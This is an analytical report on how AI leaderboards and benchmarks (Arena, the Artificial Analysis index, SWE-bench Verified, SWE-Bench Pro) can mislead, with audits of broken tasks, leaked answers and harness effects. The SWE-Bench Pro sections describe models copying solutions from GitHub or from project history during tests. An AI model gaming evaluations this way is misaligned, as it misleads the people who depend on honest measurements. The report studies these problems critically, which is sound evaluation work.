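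Arena called the last figure misleading because by its own statistics open models made up 40.9% of the total. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because adding the two groups of downloadable models gives 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience, and that the biggest laboratories often have several of the best. On their busiest days in the audit, one OpenAI model and one Google model each took part in 34% of the sampled comparisons, against 3.3% for a model from the startup Reka. These peak figures are somewhat inflated by chance, since each is the highest of several daily samples of between 100 and about 200 comparisons, but that can't explain a tenfold gap.

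The extra prompts are useful partly because voters repeat some prompts from month to month, so a company that has collected many of them has already seen some of the prompts its models will get later. Of the prompts Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of training examples from Arena. GPT-4o then judged each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of the time. The win rate was 42.7% with 30% Arena data and 49.9% with 70%, a relative gain of 112% over the copy with none. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively, so the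 Arena data made the models better at Arena-style questions without making them more knowledgeable.

Arena replied that ArenaHard differs from Arena because it has a fixed set of questions and a language model as its judge. If human voters had judged as GPT-4o did, the improvement would be worth about 200 Elo points. A gain that large is hard to believe for a company that already has a strong model, but Cohere's small model started out losing three quarters of its comparisons, so it had a lot of room to improve.

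Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings, but a test can rank existing models correctly and still overstate the progress of a model trained on similar data. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps with Arena-like prompts, though the 112% figure is of very little use for estimating how many places a company could gain on the leaderboard itself.

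### Models that quietly disappeared

Singh and colleagues also reported that Arena had silently retired 205 of the 243 models, while its public code listed only 47 as retired. They counted a model as retired if it took part in ten or fewer comparisons on average between March 3 and April 23, 2025. But 205 and 47 add up to 252, nine more than the total, so at least nine models were in both groups and were not retired silently. If all 47 listed models had also stopped appearing, as one would expect, then 158 were retired silently. That is still about two thirds of the models, enough to support the complaint about transparency.

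The evidence that Arena treated open models worse is less striking. The audit classed 88% to 89% of open models as retired, compared with 80% of proprietary models.

Retiring models can distort a ranking because the questions change over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a multilingual model retired in 2023 would have had little chance to benefit. In a simulation with four models, Singh and colleagues showed that retiring one of them halfway through can change the order of the rest. But they chose extreme win rates, with one model beating another 90% of the time on one kind of task and 20% on the other. The simulation shows that the problem can occur, but not that it has noticeably changed Arena's rankings.

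### What Arena changed

In its reply to the audit, Arena promised to mark retired models clearly. It also promised that when a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the released model's score as provisional until that model had collected 2,000 additional votes. In September 2025 Arena introduced a "preliminary" tag for any model it had tested anonymously before public release. The tag stays until the model has collected "enough fresh votes", but the announcement does not specify how many. The announcement also mentions no threshold of ten models, so the tag seems to cover more cases than Arena had promised.

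If Arena still uses the earlier figure of 2,000 and keeps counting the old votes, it may remove the tag too soon. A model that started with 3,000 votes and 14 points gained by luck would still have about nine of those points after 2,000 new votes. Arena is sometimes stricter and drops old votes altogether. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four of its leaderboards using only votes cast since the start of that month, but it gave no reason.

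As of late 2026, Arena allows private testing, tags the scores of models it has tested this way, and lists retired models publicly on GitHub. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by permanently publishing every variant's score and limiting each company to a few variants at a time, such as three. Choosing the best of three identical copies would add only about five points to the score, compared with 14 for the best of 50. Arena's changelog, which runs to October 26, 2026, mentions neither a limit nor a requirement to publish every score, although a log of leaderboard updates might not include every rule.

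Some companies have several versions of a model on the public leaderboard. Between October 2025 and March 2026, for example, Arena added five dated versions of an experimental Amazon chat model, so anyone can compare their scores. But readers can't compare the scores of variants that a company tests privately and then drops, so they can't tell whether a top score belongs to the only version a company tried or to the best of 27.

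## How composite indices are built and revised

A composite index's makers choose the tasks and decide how to mark them, so its scores depend much less on voters' taste than Arena's do, and more on the makers' own choices. The Intelligence Index is a good place to see how much these choices matter, because Artificial Analysis publishes the index's weights and revision history.

### One number from nine tests

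Version 5.0.1, which dates from November 2026, is the average of four category scores. Each category counts for 25% and contains two or three tests. The methodology page from Artificial Analysis gives these details:

| Category | Test | Task | Weight | Private tasks or answers | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Long office projects | 15% | Yes | Panel of three AI models |
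| | AutomationBench-AA | Work across simulated office apps | 5% | Yes | Program |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% | No | OpenAI model |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real open-source software | 15% | Yes | Program and OpenAI model |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Programming and system administration | 10% | No | Program |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research workflows | 15% | No | Program |
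| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 10% | Yes | Program |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual questions | 15% | Yes | OpenAI model |
| | HLE-Diamond | Very hard exam questions | 10% | No | OpenAI model |

The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka's gallery of language-model designs lists Mistral Large 4 with scores of 40.6 for Knowledge Work, 18.9 for Coding, 13.0 for Science and 31.7 for General (Raschka, 2026). These average 26.05, which matches the model's index score of 26 when rounded.

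Most of the tests produce a percentage, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo score, which Artificial Analysis converts with the formula

(Elo − 500) / 2000

and then limits to the range from 0 to 1. An extra 100 Elo points therefore add 0.05, and at a weight of 15% this moves the index by 0.75 points. A model with a 100-point lead, which wins 64% of comparisons, thus gains less than one point on its rival. The number 2,000 is as much a matter of judgment as the 15%. If the company had divided by 1,000, the same lead would have been worth 1.5 points.

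Artificial Analysis freezes each model's AA-Briefcase score when it adds the model, which keeps the index stable as newer models shift the Elo scores. Raschka warns that the Elo score on a model's page can still change later, so the published component scores may not add up exactly to the official total.

Weights can decide the order of two close models. When it launched v5 in October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 46% on FrontierCode and 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 42% and 63%. The index gives these two tests equal weight, and on these two alone the models tie:

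| Weights (FrontierCode : Terminal-Bench-Science) | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 60 : 40 | 51.2 | 50.4 |
| 50 : 50 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| 40 : 60 | 53.8 | 54.6 |

A software company could sensibly choose the first set of weights, and a research institute could sensibly choose the last. The two models scored 58 and 57 on the full index.

### The same name for different tests

In January 2026 version 4.0 replaced version 3, and the top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, as VentureBeat reported. The models hadn't got worse. Artificial Analysis had swapped three easy tests for three hard ones. This is metric drift, a change in what a number measures while its name stays the same, and it has continued since. None of the ten tests in v4.0 survives unchanged:

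| Test in v4.0 | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| IFBench | Removed in June |
| GPQA Diamond | Removed in September |
| 𝜏²-Bench Telecom | Replaced in June by a banking test, which AutomationBench replaced in September |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Replaced by version 2.1 in June and 4.0 in September |
| GDPval-AA | Revised in June, removed in October |
| AA-LCR | Revised in September, removed in October |
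| SciCode | Removed in October |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Replaced by HLE-Diamond in October |
| CritPt | Replaced by the hard subset of version 2 in October |
| AA-Omniscience | Cut from 6,000 questions to 3,000, with many changed, in October |

Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index six times between September and November (versions 4.2, 4.3, 4.3.1, 4.3.2, 5.0 and 5.0.1). Some revisions were small, but even a small one can change a model's score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in October. By November 17 it scored 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The increase probably came from version 5.0.1, which regraded the physics test in between.

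Drift in an index's scale makes trends easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported in July that six laboratories had a model scoring above 50, "up from two in early June". But MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the ranking from June 7, shows at least eight. The counts differ because Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced v4.1 of the index on June 16, which lowered Claude Opus 4.8 from 61 to 56 and took most of the eight laboratories below 50. If both counts in the July report use v4.1, the report is correct and the number of laboratories tripled. A reader who compared the report with a table saved in early June would have thought the number had fallen from eight to six.

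Revisions also change how models compare with each other. On September 3, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new model scored 61, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to v4.2 of its index, on which GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by four points.

Only about one point of that four-point lead came directly from the two tests that v4.2 added. GPT-6 Astra led by about 85 Elo points on AA-Briefcase, worth 0.6 index points under the current conversion, and by five percentage points on GDP.pdf, which then had a weight of 10% and so added 0.5. The other three points or so must have come from rounding, grading changes and the removal or reweighting of older tests. GDPval-AA, for example, fell from 20% of the index to 10%.

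Claude Fable 5.1 stayed first in v4.2, but GPT-6 Astra had overtaken it by the launch of v5. Another composite index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, already had them in that order, with 166 points for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. I know of no sign that Artificial Analysis picks tests to help a particular company, but it can see which models a revision would help before it publishes, and it chooses when to publish. It wrote in September that it had "deliberately held back updates" during several major launches to keep the index stable.

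The most consequential change was to the gap between open-weight models and the leader. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 3 points behind on v4.3 and 12 points behind on v5. But Moonshot had not yet released the model's weights, and the best models that people could download were 26 points behind. Within a few weeks, a policymaker could have heard that open models trailed by 3, 12 or 26 points, all based on the same index.

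The old index may have overrated open models because their developers had trained them on public test questions, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Two tests with public questions, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, account for about 6.9 of the 12 points after weighting. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by 31 percentage points on the first and 25 on the second. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is also public, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every other model. The size of the gap depends heavily on which abilities the index includes.

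### Why the tests have to change

Researchers call a test saturated when every leading model passes it. Keeping such a test in the index would add nearly the same number of points to every top score, so it would no longer help distinguish the models. Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench and GPQA Diamond for this reason, but still runs both and publishes the results separately.

CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, shows how quickly a benchmark can saturate. When Artificial Analysis added it in January 2026, the best model scored 11.5%. By October, seven leading models could each solve 30 of the 70 problems in all five attempts. The company now counts only the other 40. Some of the improvement may be due to a rule change, because the new version gives models a tool for running code.

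Removing easy problems lowers scores and spreads them out, though the scores are valid with or without those problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the 40 hard problems and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both also solved all 30 easy ones, their scores on the full set would be 84% and 78%, and the gap between them would shrink from 11 percentage points to about six.

Good replacement benchmarks are hard to find. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for creating meaningful frontier benchmarks.

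One way to correct for drift is to run old models on the new tests, but hard tests separate weak models poorly. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb used v4.1 scores for models going back to 2023 and found that Solar Mini, a small model, ranked above the stronger Mixtral 8×7B and Llama 2 70B. When nearly every answer is wrong, a few lucky ones can decide the order. Rerunning everything also takes time and money. In early November, Raschka found v5.0 totals for only 15 of the 87 models in the gallery that had a page on the company's site. Artificial Analysis has also launched a separate Progress Index to follow models over time, though joining scales across years also causes problems.

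### What outsiders can check

Artificial Analysis publishes a lot about how it tests. Anyone can read its prompts, weights, turn limits and rules for extracting answers, and can download Stirrup, the harness it uses for several of the tests. For GDPval-AA it even lists the version numbers of hundreds of software packages.

Tests with private tasks or answers now make up 60% of Artificial Analysis's index, up from 40% in v4.2 and 20% before that. As with AutomationBench, this secrecy guards against leaks but prevents outsiders from finding mistakes, which are common enough to matter. Artificial Analysis had to correct the answers to 16 of the 100 public questions in AA-LCR, a test of reading long documents. Outsiders can't check FrontierCode's 132 private tasks in the same way. Cognition launched FrontierCode on the same day that Artificial Analysis gave it 15% of the index, so other researchers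 had no time to examine even its published rules first.

Publishing a sample of the questions is a partial solution. Artificial Analysis released 600 of the original 6,000 AA-Omniscience questions and later removed all 600 from the test. It has since released a new sample, calibrated so that models score about as well on it as on the private questions. Outsiders can use such a sample to judge what kind of questions the test contains and perhaps to estimate how many have wrong answers. They can't use it to find the particular errors that affect a ranking, but an independent auditor who had signed a confidentiality agreement could find them.

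Private questions are also not completely secret. To test a closed model, Artificial Analysis has to send the questions to servers that the developer or one of its partners controls. The developer doesn't receive the correct answers, but only a contract could stop it from keeping the questions.

### Error margins

VentureBeat reported in January that Artificial Analysis had run certain models more than ten times and estimated a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1% for the index. The v5 announcement gives scores as whole numbers, with no margins of error in its text.

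As with Terminal-Bench 4.0, repeat runs leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. For a score near 50%, the 40 physics problems have a standard error of up to 7.9 percentage points, or 0.8 index points at a weight of 10%. The corresponding figures are 0.9 for Terminal-Bench-Science, 0.7 for FrontierCode and 0.6 for Terminal-Bench. Combining these with the smaller contributions of the other tests, and leaving out AA-Briefcase, gives

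√(0.8² + 0.9² + 0.7² + 0.6² + …) ≈ 1.5 index points

The 95% interval could therefore be as wide as ±3 points. Comparisons between two models are more precise, because both take the same tasks and an unusually hard set lowers both scores. But even if the errors in the two scores had a correlation of 0.8, the difference between the scores would have a standard error of about one point, so Claude Opus 5.5's one-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is too small to establish which is better at this kind of work.

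### AI models as judges

AA-Briefcase uses a panel of three judge models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Artificial Analysis picks one of them for each verdict instead of having all three vote. If a judge is biased towards its own family of models, the other two can't outvote it, but it gives only about a third of the verdicts.

Suppose a Claude model and a model from Meta are equally good, but the Claude judge prefers Claude's work 60% of the time. If that judge decided every comparison, Claude would gain about 70 Elo points, or 0.5 points on the index. If it decides a third of them and the other judges are neutral, Claude wins 53.3% overall and gains 23 Elo points, or less than 0.2 points on the index. The panel helps, but if all three judges favour their own families equally, the bias cancels out only among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Models from Meta or Moonshot, which have no judge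 on the panel, would be at a slight disadvantage against all three.

Four other tests, which together carry 45% of the weight, use a single OpenAI model wherever they need an AI judge. The scope for favouritism is small on HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, where the judge mostly checks whether a short answer matches the correct one. It is larger on FrontierCode, where the judge applies a rubric to code. The results at the launch of v5 are somewhat reassuring, because no OpenAI model came first on any of these four tests, and the two tests that GPT-6 Astra led have no AI judge. OpenAI's models could still have received a few undeserved points on the four tests.

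Replacing a grader can change scores even when the models' answers stay the same. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three graders, from OpenAI, Alibaba and Google, with one newer OpenAI model, chosen for its strong agreement with human judgment. It updated the banking test at the same time. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, nearly as much as the three-point gap across the top three models in July.

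Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis had to replace two Google models it used as judges because Google was retiring them. Once a closed judge is gone, nobody can reproduce the old scores exactly. An open-weight judge avoids this problem because anyone can keep a copy. For this reason, Artificial Analysis chose an open-weight model to simulate the customer in one of its earlier tests.

### Services and single models

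A closed model's score measures a service, which may involve more than one model. In June the top entry was "Claude Fable 5 (with Opus 4.8 fallback)", in which a second model answers when the first doesn't. An open-weight entry is normally a single model that anyone could run by itself. Comparing the two is fair for a customer, who only cares about the answer, but it is less fair as evidence of how far open models lag behind closed ones, because some of the difference may come from the system around the model.

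Artificial Analysis removes some of these differences. On GDP.pdf, for instance, it extracts the text of each document itself instead of using the document features that companies build into their services, because it wants to compare the models. Surge AI, which created the test, sends the original files and uses a different judge, so its scores for the same 100 tasks aren't comparable with Artificial Analysis's.

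A single model's score can also vary widely with how much computing it is allowed to use. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs about ten times as much per task. That 23-point difference is about twice the 12-point gap between closed and open models.

### What the "hallucination rate" measures

AA-Omniscience asks factual questions and lets models decline to answer. Artificial Analysis reports two numbers from it: accuracy, which is the share of all questions a model answers correctly, and the hallucination rate. Many readers would take a hallucination rate of 88% to mean that 88% of a model's answers are false. In fact it is

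wrong answers / (all questions − correct answers)

so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. The figures that VentureBeat reported for two models in January show how much this matters. Per 100 questions, they work out as follows:

| | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54 | 43 |
| Wrong | 40 | 33 |
| Declined or partly answered | 6 | 24 |
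| Hallucination rate | 88% | 58% |
| Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong answers | 43% | 43% |

When these models answered, they were wrong equally often. Gemini's rate is higher because it declined to answer less often when it lacked the correct answer. That is a fault, especially in medicine or law, but the rate does not mean that Gemini was wrong 88% of the time.

The rate can also get worse when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 40 questions correctly and 30 wrongly, and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 30/60, or 50%. If the next version correctly answers 20 of the questions the first one declined and nothing else changes, the rate rises to 30/40, or 75%, even though the number of wrong answers is the same.

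The index scores non-hallucination on AA-Omniscience as one minus the hallucination rate, so a model that declines every question gets full marks on this component. In v4.0, accuracy and non-hallucination each had a weight of 6.25%, so such a model would have earned 6.25 index points from AA-Omniscience, compared with 5.3 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.1 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Since v4.1, accuracy has counted twice as much as non-hallucination, which puts both models ahead of one that never answers.

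## Errors and leaked answers in the underlying tests

If a test rejects correct answers, or if models have already seen the answers, the error carries over into every leaderboard that uses the test, and careful weighting can't correct it. Coding benchmarks are a well-documented case, because OpenAI audited two of the most popular ones in 2026 and withdrew its support from both.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

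SWE-bench, which dates from 2023, takes its tasks from problems that developers have already solved in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem, often a bug report, and the project's code from before the fix. It must write a patch, or set of changes to that code. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, two sets of tests grade the patch. One set fails on the old code and passes if the patch solves the problem. The other passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, to show that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model never sees the tests, and it gets credit only if its patch passes all of them.

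The projects' developers wrote these tests to check their own fixes, so a different fix that works just as well may fail them. To remove tasks with this problem, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 tasks in 2024, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, only six percentage points higher than six months earlier. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures.

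### Why "60% of the benchmark is broken" is a misreading

From the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI picked 138 that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those reviewed and 16.4% of the full benchmark. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because models tend to fail tasks that reject correct solutions, so such faults were most likely among the tasks OpenAI picked.

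That figure is a minimum, because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests can be passed, but they may accept incomplete patches. Some may require an unstated detail that o3 memorized from its training data.

Of the 82 faulty tasks, 49 had tests that were too narrow, accepting only one way of writing the solution. In one such task, the model has to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named get_annotation, but that name doesn't appear in the task description. A working patch that uses another name fails before the tests run.

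Another 26 tasks had tests that check for things the description doesn't ask for. One comes from a change that fixed three problems with the same mathematical function. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

If all 82 tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above February's best score.

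### Answers in the training data

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an edit_only parameter that was missing from the task description, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that the project had added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2".

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task to draw out memorized material. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced the new code and the exact line numbers where it belonged. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

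GPT-5 had the correct answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for that. A bigger weakness is that OpenAI did not say how many tasks were affected. It reported only that all three models could reproduce fixes or descriptions for "certain tasks", which could mean five or 200. The experiment shows that answers had leaked, but not how many points any model gained as a result.

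According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), Liang and colleagues found in 2025 that models could recall file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench, compared with up to 53% for files from outside it. The 53% suggests that a model can often get a path right without having seen the benchmark, so the gap between the two figures is better evidence of memorization than either figure alone.

More recent scores are also hard to explain without some memory of the answers or lucky guessing. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 attempted 492 of the 500 tasks without internet access. Using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, it passed 422 of 447 ordinary tasks and at least 36 of the 45 hardest, for a total of at least 458. OpenAI found 82 of the 500 tasks faulty, which leaves only 418 others, so at least 40 of the passes must be on tasks OpenAI found faulty.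 Some of those faults may have been milder than OpenAI thought, and a strong model can sometimes guess a function's name from a project's conventions, though a model that remembers the original fix wouldn't need to guess.

### SWE-Bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, which sells data to AI developers. The benchmark's public part has 731 tasks in several programming languages. The best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

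OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too, and described the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarized that about 30% of the tasks were broken, this time as a share of the whole benchmark. On July 8, less than five months after recommending SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI retracted the recommendation.

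Some tasks had tests that failed models for following the instructions. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description asked for one space and the hidden test expected two. Other tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete patch could pass. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task to build a cache, a store of recently used data. The tests checked only how the cache handled errors, so one that never stored or returned anything would pass.

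### What a score of 80% means when 30% of tasks are broken

If 30% of tasks are broken, it may seem that no model could honestly score above 70%. That would be true if every broken task were impossible, but the tasks with weak tests are too easy, and a model can pass them without doing anything wrong. The engineers considered weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review put this at 4.1%. Adding these tasks back raises the ceiling:

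| | Agent review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Broken tasks that are too easy | about 30 | about 69 |
| Highest score without passing any other broken task | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Other broken tasks passed at a score of 80.3% | at least 26 | at least 36 |

A score of 72% therefore needn't be suspicious. A score of 80.3%, or 587 tasks, means the model passed at least 26 tasks whose tests or descriptions should have made a correct solution fail. A "broken" task can sometimes still be passed, so a model could have passed some of these by guessing what the tests checked for. It could also have memorized the original fix or looked it up during the evaluation.

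VentureBeat reported in May, based on an audit by the benchmark company Datacurve, that SWE-Bench Pro's test environment included each project's full history of changes. That history contained the correct solution, so a model could easily look it up in the files it was working on.

Models with internet access could also find the fix online. Dan and colleagues report that one frontier model copied the correct solution from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. When they blocked GitHub, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 are worth nearly 16 points on a benchmark of 731 tasks, although a few would probably have failed on a second attempt even with GitHub available. The model could apparently have solved most of the 351 without copying, so copying does not show that a model lacked the ability to solve a task.

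Independent testers can prevent much of the copying that happens during a test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes running the older benchmark with no network access and deleting all project history dated after the original problem. These steps don't address answers that a model learned in training.

### Artificial Analysis drops the test

Artificial Analysis had removed a hard version of SWE-Bench Pro from its Coding Agent Index about three weeks before OpenAI's retraction. This is a separate index that ranks models together with the coding tools that run them. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis removed the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the project history.

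Replacing the flawed SWE-Bench Pro, one of the index's three tests, with Datacurve's DeepSWE changed which company's product ranked higher. GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73. The index was an average of the three tests, so the 11-point rise means that GPT-5.5 scored about 33 points higher on DeepSWE than on SWE-Bench Pro, where it had scored 31.

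DeepSWE itself stayed in the index only until October. Cognition's FrontierCode has since replaced it, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. Artificial Analysis now also uses software and AI judges to check records of what the models did, and gives zero to any attempt that copied the answer. On its terminal test, a model keeps its points if it searches for the solution, finds nothing and then works it out alone.

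### How far to trust the audits

OpenAI's own models compete on these benchmarks, so it is not a neutral auditor. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the July audit coincided with the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also had little reason to like a test on which GPT-5.5 had done badly in an outside ranking. It didn't publish its labels for individual tasks (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*), so nobody outside the company can check which tasks it counted as broken or why.

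The best evidence that OpenAI was right came from Scale AI, which had good reason to defend its own benchmark. Dan and colleagues, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, reviewed all 731 tasks, which took 23 engineers 404 hours. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the benchmark and more than twice OpenAI's estimate.

Most of this difference seems to come from different definitions of a fault. In 228 of the repaired tasks, the main problem was the grading software or test environment, such as a run that tested the entire project and ran out of memory. Another 21 tasks had no defect that fit the researchers' categories. Without these two groups, 231 tasks remain, or 31.6%, which is very close to OpenAI's figure. The two lists may still contain different tasks, and we can't tell how much they overlap without OpenAI's labels.

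The repairs also show how often the models had been right. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks with corrected instructions. Every model and tool they had tried on the old version had failed 18 of these, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of the 27. For each correction to pass, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the answer had to solve the task from the new instructions.

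On the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%. Faulty tests had therefore lowered the old scores, and copied answers had raised them. The new scores may still be somewhat too high, because the tasks are public and older than the models, which may have memorized some of the fixes.

### An audit trail for every score

Ganhotra's article, which *Communications of the ACM* has accepted for publication, proposes a simple rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also have to publish

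- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed,
- which unstated details the tests require,
- what the publisher did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains,
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

The second score would be especially useful. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, a model that passed 587 tasks could have passed all 482 sound ones, or all 249 broken ones and only 338 sound ones. Its score on the sound tasks could therefore be anywhere from 70% to 100%, and the published score of 80.3% doesn't show where in that range it falls.

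Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, for example, it announced a score of 73.1% on a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)" but disclosed nothing about the test's contents or how anyone had checked it. Companies already publish some of what the trail would include. In the same announcement, OpenAI acknowledged evidence of memorization on SWE-Bench Pro, and Anthropic made a similar disclosure for Claude Opus 4.7. Both companies put these disclosures in notes to the scores, where few readers will see them.

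Publishing a full audit trail would give future models some of the answers, because it would list the unstated details that tests require. That hardly matters for a public benchmark whose answers are already online. For a private benchmark, the publisher could release both scores and the number of faults of each kind without describing individual tasks, but an outside auditor would then have to confirm the numbers.

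### How much the harness can move a score

Even a perfect test doesn't measure the model alone, because the harness decides which tools the model has and how much of its earlier work it can see. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, measured the effect by running the same OpenAI models on SWE-Bench Pro in two harnesses. Terminus-2 gives a model nothing but a command line, while Codex is OpenAI's own product. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives these scores:

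| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Announced by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

GPT-5.4 mini gained 12.4 points just from the change of harness. With 731 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two scores near 50% is at most about 2.6 points, so a gain that large can't be due to chance. GPT-5.4's four-point gain is less certain.

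The harness can also affect which company seems to be ahead. In Terminus-2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.4%, about the same as GPT-5.4. Anthropic had announced a score of 51.6%, so a table of the companies' own figures would have shown GPT-5.4 six points ahead.

Effects this large are not typical. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified and, unlike most earlier researchers, repeated runs without changing anything. In the median case, 13% of outcomes on the 45 hardest tasks changed, whether they switched harnesses or reran the same one. On the larger set of tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than five points in eight of 12 comparisons.

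The exceptions depended on the model. With one Qwen model, a harness called OpenCode scored eight to nine points lower than the other two harnesses, apparently because it didn't let the model continue answers that had hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model on the hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than one of them.

CAIS may have found larger effects because OpenAI develops its models and Codex together. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained on one harness's records scored as much as 29 points lower in another. Tight limits on memory also make the harness matter more. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to about 20,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time. A harness that shortened old output and intervened when the model got stuck raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.

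Harnesses with similar scores can differ in how much they cost to run. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that one harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, although their pass rates were within eight points of each other. The study had only 50 tasks, and the harnesses may not count tokens in exactly the same way, but neither problem could plausibly explain a difference that large.

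*Position* (2026) proposes that leaderboards require every entry to state the model, harness version, exact test environment and dataset version. Artificial Analysis does part of this in its Coding Agent Index, where each row is a specific combination of model, harness and settings.

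## Who pays the evaluators

Even a complete record of how someone ran a test doesn't show who paid for it. Arena, Artificial Analysis, Scale AI, Epoch AI and METR all get money, access or both from companies whose models they evaluate. Arena and Artificial Analysis run the best-known rankings, Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro, and Epoch AI maintains benchmarks and a trend database. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them.

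### Income, owners and customers

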